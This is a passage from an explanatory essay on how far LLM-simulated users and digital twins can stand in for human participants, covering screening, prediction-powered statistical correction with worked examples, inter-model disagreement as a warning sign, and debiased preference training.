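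Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how much these twins reveal about individuals. They used 12 experiments from the same data, each of which gave different people different versions of a question. Among people who saw the same version, they measured the correlation between each person's answer and their twin's. The median correlation was 0.028, where 0 means no relationship. In one experiment, people became more willing to gamble when the options described losses instead of gains. The twins showed a similar effect (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003, so assigning the twins to the wrong people would have made almost no difference to how well their answers matched.

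A simulator can also pass a test of known effects because it produces effects in nearly every experiment. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, though that seems unlikely to explain so many cases.

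Simulated choices can be accurate overall and still give misleading results. Egami and colleagues (2024) showed that labels with 90% accuracy could still put an estimated relationship off by about 30%. This can happen when errors are more common in some of the groups a researcher wants to compare. A model playing users might get 90% of all choices right but make most of its mistakes when playing older people, which would make a comparison of age groups badly wrong.

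### Simulating first and testing with people

The second approach, "simulate-then-validate", doesn't need the simulator to be as accurate. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of an assistant and can afford to test three on people. Simulated users rank all 40, and people try the top three. The simulation only affects which versions people see, so its errors may waste some of the human test but can't by themselves lead to a false claim about what people like.

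Gröner and Chiou tested their writing assistant in simulation first and then with people. The human test worked as intended, but the simulation had not helped much in choosing what to test.

Screening helps less the more often the simulator approves ideas that don't work. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work, and a simulator has both of the extreme rates that Cui, Li and Zhou found. It would approve about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. Only about 10% of the approved ideas would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

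Ranking the ideas by the size of their simulated effects might work better than accepting every significant one. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment by Manning and colleagues (2024) in which the simulation got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. Screening is therefore most reliable for large effects, which even a small human pilot would probably detect.

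Screening can also reject a version that people would have liked, and nobody would find out. A developer could guard against this by including a few low-ranked versions in the human test.

### Correcting a simulated average

Statistical correction requires a calibration sample, a smaller set of cases with both human and simulated answers. The simplest version is

corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the calibration sample

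If the simulator's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the second term subtracts that amount. The formula still gives the right average when the errors differ from case to case, as long as the calibration sample is representative. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that, for averages, it follows the logic of the difference estimator, a classical survey method.

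Here is an example with invented numbers. A simulator makes 10,000 picks between a short answer, A, and a long one, B, and 70% of the picks favour A. In a separate sample of 200 cases with both human and simulated picks, 68% of the simulated picks and 55% of the human picks favour A. The simulator was 13 points too high in that sample, so the corrected estimate is

70% + (55% − 68%) = 57%

With 10,000 picks, the uncorrected 70% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance in sampling) of only about half a point. Another million simulated picks would reduce that error but leave the figure about 13 points too high.

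Whether the corrected estimate is better than simply asking the 200 people depends on how often the two labels disagree. The human picks alone give an estimate of 55% with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 points. For the corrected estimate, most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between the human and simulated picks. Each difference is 0 if the picks agree and 1 or −1 if they don't, so the variance of the differences is the disagreement rate minus the square of their average. If the picks disagree in 30% of cases, the standard error is

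√((0.30 − 0.13²) / 200 + (0.70 × 0.30) / 10,000) = 3.8 points

The 10,000 simulated picks have made the estimate worse than the one from the 200 people alone. If the picks disagree with people's choices in only 15% of cases, the standard error is 2.6 points, which would take about 360 people to reach without simulated picks. In this example, the simulated picks improve the estimate only if they disagree with people less than about 26% of the time. GPT-4 disagreed with real people more often than that in Dong and colleagues' OpinionQA test.

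A weighted version avoids most of this loss by relying less on a poor simulator:

corrected average = human average + w × (simulated average overall − simulated average in the calibration sample)

With w = 1, this is the same formula as before, since 55% + (70% − 68%) is also 57%. With w = 0, it ignores the simulator. The best weight depends on how closely the human and simulated picks move together, which researchers can estimate from the calibration sample. In the example it is about 0.41 with 30% disagreement and 0.75 with 15%. The table shows the standard errors and the number of people who would give the same precision:

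| Method | 30% disagreement | 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 people alone | 3.5 points (200 people) | 3.5 points (200 people) |
| Full correction | 3.8 points (172 people) | 2.6 points (360 people) |
| Best weight | 3.2 points (235 people) | 2.5 points (401 people) |

Even the poorer simulator now helps a little. The gain would be somewhat less certain in practice, because a small calibration sample gives only a rough estimate of the best weight.

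### What the correction assumes

The calibration sample has to come from the same population that the simulated users represent, or researchers have to weight it to match. If the 200 people in the sample are all students and the 10,000 simulated users include pensioners, the correction will fix the simulator's errors about students but may add new ones about pensioners. The correction also can't account for differences between the people who volunteered and those who declined.

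The simulator must not have learned from the human answers in the calibration sample. If it had, it would make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small. The model, its instructions and the way the candidates are presented should also be the same in the calibration sample as in the rest of the data. For example, a correction measured with the candidates in random order wouldn't remove the position bias from picks made with a fixed order.

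Reusing an old correction for a new question requires a further assumption. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) studies this for companies that want to try product changes on simulated customers. On data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of real headline tests, the raw model answers recovered only 39% of the effect found in people, and a flexible correction recovered the rest. Averaging several answers for each simulated person also helps by reducing random variation in the model's answers.

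But a correction learned from past headlines works on a new one only if simulated and human answers are related in the same way as before. Persson and colleagues point out that past data can't show this holds for something new, and that the assumption is hardest to defend where simulation would save the most. A developer who measures a simulator's errors on last year's chatbots would face the same problem with a chatbot that writes in a new style.

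### How much the correction has gained

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried four ways of simulating answers to three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, the methods' average errors ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. Correction with 100 human answers and a tuned weight reduced these errors to between 3% and 5%.

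This result is mostly due to the 100 people. Adding the simulated answers helped as much as adding at most 14% more people, and usually much less, so the human answers alone would have done nearly as well. When the simulated answers were given full weight, they made the estimates less precise in every case, equivalent to losing between 14% and 73% of the human sample. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction instead of for training the simulator.

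Larger studies found similarly small gains. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), cited by Hullman and colleagues, combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two American surveys and found that the best language models added the equivalent of 2.6% more people on health questions and 2.8% more on opinion questions. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys added about 7% to 12%. Language models may still be useful for new questions that have no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rated their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

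The gains are small because the simulated answers correlate only weakly with the human ones. With many simulated answers and the best weight, the correction reduces the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, a sample would be about as precise as one twice its size without the correction. The highest correlation among the 12 experiments in Wang and colleagues' test was 0.26, at which 100 people would give about the precision of 107. A larger calibration sample would measure the twins' average error better, but it wouldn't add the information about individuals that the twins lack.

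### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Before paying for human answers, researchers could cheaply compare results from different models for clues about which simulated results need human checking. Zerhoudi (2026) tested this in *Wrong Together* by having six models answer 60 questions from international opinion surveys as people from 12 countries, then comparing the results with existing human answers.

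Some estimates were levels, such as the share of people in Kenya who choose a certain option, and others were differences between two countries' shares. Zerhoudi counted the models' average estimate as bad if it was clearly more than ten percentage points off, and as good if it was clearly within ten points. The test excluded 48% of the differences because the samples were too small to tell.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the models disagreed more on a randomly chosen bad estimate than on a randomly chosen good one. A useless warning sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Disagreement scored 0.87 for differences between countries but only 0.71 for levels.

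An invented example shows why differences are easier:

| | Country X | Country Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose the option | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Estimate from every model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The models agree perfectly, but both levels are 20 points too high, which comparing the models with each other would not reveal. The difference between the countries is correct because the same error affects both and cancels out. In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country.

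Asking several models was a much better way to find bad estimates of differences than asking one model many times, although repeated asking can reveal label noise. For five of the six models, variation in the model's own answers predicted its bad estimates with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.58, while disagreement between models predicted them with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

The warning sign also worked less well on the models' most common choices. When Zerhoudi kept only the top choice for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for levels. A score below 0.5 means the models tended to agree more on the bad estimates. This is a concern for preference datasets because the most popular candidate is usually the one of interest.

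If a researcher had people check the 20% of differences with the most disagreement and kept the simulated results for the rest, the share of bad estimates among the remaining cases that could be judged would fall from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement helps decide what to check first, but more than half of these remaining estimates would still be bad.

Human answers from other countries did more to reduce the shared errors. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each answer option in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error on levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse. The method helped most on questions where the models made similar errors in all seven countries, and very little where the errors varied. It did not change how much the models disagreed, because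 it moved all their estimates by the same amount.

### From survey shares to individual picks

Some results from preference datasets, such as FSPO's win rate, are also shares, so the same correction applies to them. That win rate was about 14 points higher with simulated users than with people. If GPT-4o had also played the 50 people in the human trial and judged the same pairs of answers, the two sets of choices could have served as a calibration sample for a much larger simulated test.

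Errors in simulated choices may also cancel when researchers compare learning methods. If simulated users overrate two methods by the same 14 points, the measured difference between the methods is still correct. But the errors won't cancel if the simulator favours one method more than people would, as GPT-4o might favour FaRM. Researchers need human choices for both methods to check whether the errors cancel.

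In a preference dataset, the candidates change with every question and often only one user sees a given set, whereas a survey gives thousands of people the same question and answer options. A correction to "the share who pick A" therefore makes sense only if A is a type of candidate, such as the shorter answer or the more cautious action. The simulation's error for each type may also differ between groups of users. Dividing the 200 people in the example into ten groups would leave 20 in each, and the standard error from a group's human picks alone would be about 11 percentage points.

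Correcting an average doesn't correct any individual user's picks. In the example with 30% disagreement, about 3,000 of the 10,000 simulated picks would still be wrong after the estimate changed from 70% to 57%. Changing 1,300 randomly chosen A picks to B would make the dataset's total match the estimate, but it would make the picks less accurate. People chose A in about 68% of the cases where the simulator did, so roughly 900 of the 1,300 changes would turn a correct pick into a wrong one. Kirk and colleagues found the same gap between totals and individuals when GPT-4o played their 530 participants.

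A dataset maker could instead use the calibration sample to attach a probability to each pick. In the example, a simulated A would become "68% likely to prefer A", and a simulated B "73% likely to prefer B". These labels would better reflect the simulator's mistakes, and a learning method could give less weight to uncertain ones. Identifying which users the simulator had misunderstood would still take more information about them, preferably some of their own choices.

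Training can also correct for a model's mistakes without changing most of its individual labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on 5,000 pairs of images. People had labelled a quarter of the pairs, and a vision-language model labelled the rest. The model agreed with people 83% of the time on one dataset but gave less weight than they did to whether an image looked like a photograph. Their method, DeDPO, keeps the model's labels for the pairs that people did not label. Where a person and the model disagreed, it pushes the image generator more strongly towards the person's choice, to offset similar mistakes in the other pairs.

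In a blind test, about 20 raters compared images from the corrected generator with images from one trained on the same mixture without correction. They preferred the corrected generator's images 54.1% of the time, excluding ties (95% interval 50.4% to 57.7%). Images from a generator trained only on human labels, with four times as many of them, beat the corrected generator's by a similarly small margin. This is modest but direct evidence that a limited number of human choices can make simulated ones more useful for training. However, Pham and colleagues trained each generator to suit people in general. Personalising a generator would require knowing how the labeller's mistakes differ between users, which a single correction for everyone can't show.

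For an invented user like Grog, the calibration sample would have to come from people who read his profile and choose for him. Researchers could then use their answers to correct GPT-4o's estimate of how often readers would choose the cautious option for Grog.
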